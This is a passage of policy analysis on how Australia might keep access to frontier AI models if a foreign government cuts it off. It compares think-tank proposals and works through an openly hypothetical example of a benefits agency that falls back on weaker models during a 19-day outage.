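The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) had already criticised this approach in June, in response to a report by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. The article argues that Australia's minerals and data centres are valuable but can't compel a country that controls the models, and that another government can later refuse whatever Australia wins by bargaining. It recommends that Canberra identify the functions that must never stop, then build or buy Australian-controlled systems for them. The Strategist's July article suggests core government, payments, the power grid and defence.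 It also proposes that the government take a stake in an Australian developer and become its main customer.

Anthropic's older models kept working throughout the June suspension, so the June article overstates how far access "fails discretely", meaning that a country either has it or doesn't. Merchant's argument also has a gap, because outside cyber defence a fallback only has to be better than no model at all.

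Their plans would work differently in a three-week cut. Merchant would rely mainly on an exemption that Australia had negotiated. If the order covered Australia anyway, ministers would use the public agreements to press for a quick return. Agencies with weights on classified machines would carry on, but most others would wait. Under the Strategist's plan, essential services would already be running on Australian models, so they would need nobody's permission. Businesses outside the protected list would be no better off than under Merchant's plan.

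The Strategist's July article proposes that agencies with the most sensitive data use an Australian-hosted model all the time. If that model were weaker than the best one available, they would be using a weaker model for 346 days a year to be safe during the other 19. For many tasks, they would lose less by normally using the best model and keeping a weaker one ready.

USSC is closer to Merchant and wants priority for trusted allies, or tiers of access for vetted users. But it quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser on President Trump's AI strategy, who expects American licensing to be informal and without consistent rules. If he is right, Australia can't be sure that an exemption will hold, and a fallback becomes more valuable.

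The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Merchant also wants inference inside Australia for sensitive government and commercial work. They disagree about how to spend the next few billion dollars, and a full national AI programme seems a poor use of that money when an agency can buy a server and download an open model within months.

### An illustration: nineteen days without the main model

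In an example with invented figures, a government agency that pays benefits loses its main model for 19 days, 13 of them working days. The agency has tested an older or open model on the same tasks and recorded how often each model's work needs no correction. Staff have to redo the rest.

| Task | Items a day | Main model succeeds | Fallback succeeds | Benefit kept | Extra staff hours a day, with fallback | Extra staff hours a day, with no model |
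|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 4,000 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 30 | 970 |
| Answering public enquiries | 10,000 | 96% | 90% | 94% | 60 | 960 |
| Checking payment claims | 2,000 | 95% | 85% | 89% | 100 | 950 |
| Writing classified briefs | 20 | 90% | 80% | 89% | 6 | 54 |
| Finding security flaws in software | 20 | 80% | 30% | 38% | 80 | 128 |

The share of the benefit kept is the fallback model's success rate divided by the main model's. The extra hours of work depend on how long a person needs to handle each failed item. At 15 minutes a letter, for example, 120 more failures a day add 30 hours of work.

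With no model, the agency would need 3,062 extra hours of work a day, or about 408 full-time staff. With the weaker fallback model, it would need 276 extra hours, or about 37 staff. The fallback therefore avoids 91% of the extra work, even though it does one of the five tasks poorly.

The choice of fallback also depends on whether a task can wait and who may see the data:

- **Letters and enquiries:** A second commercial supplier is enough. If an order covers every American developer, the agency can move this work to its own open model.
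- **Payment claims:** People need the money to live on, so this service has to survive even a general order. The agency needs an open-weight model on machines under Australian control, with staff checking doubtful claims.
- **Classified briefs:** These need an installed model on a secure platform. Last year's version will do.
- **Security flaws:** An older model is too weak, and attackers will not wait 19 days. The agency needs a second frontier developer or a place on Washington's list of approved users. Until it has one, specialists should check the most exposed systems first.
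- **Rewriting old software:** The agency can postpone this, so it needs no fallback.

None of these tasks requires a national model unless security rules forbid using foreign model weights for payment claims. In that case, a small Australian model might be worth paying for because it would have one clear purpose.

Suppose two servers can handle the letters, enquiries and claims, and cost A$1 million a year including staff and electricity. In this cut-off, they would save about A$2.8 million of staff time at A$80 an hour. Counting only staff time, they would pay for themselves only if such a cut-off happened at least once every three years or so. But the agency doesn't have the nearly 400 spare people needed to do the work by hand, so the main loss would be late payments to the public.

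The agency could also run its routine letters on the open model all year, which would save fees and keep its engineers in practice. It should measure the success rates before it needs them. With a random sample of 400 past cases, it can estimate a rate near 90% to within about three percentage points, and it can repeat the test whenever either model changes.
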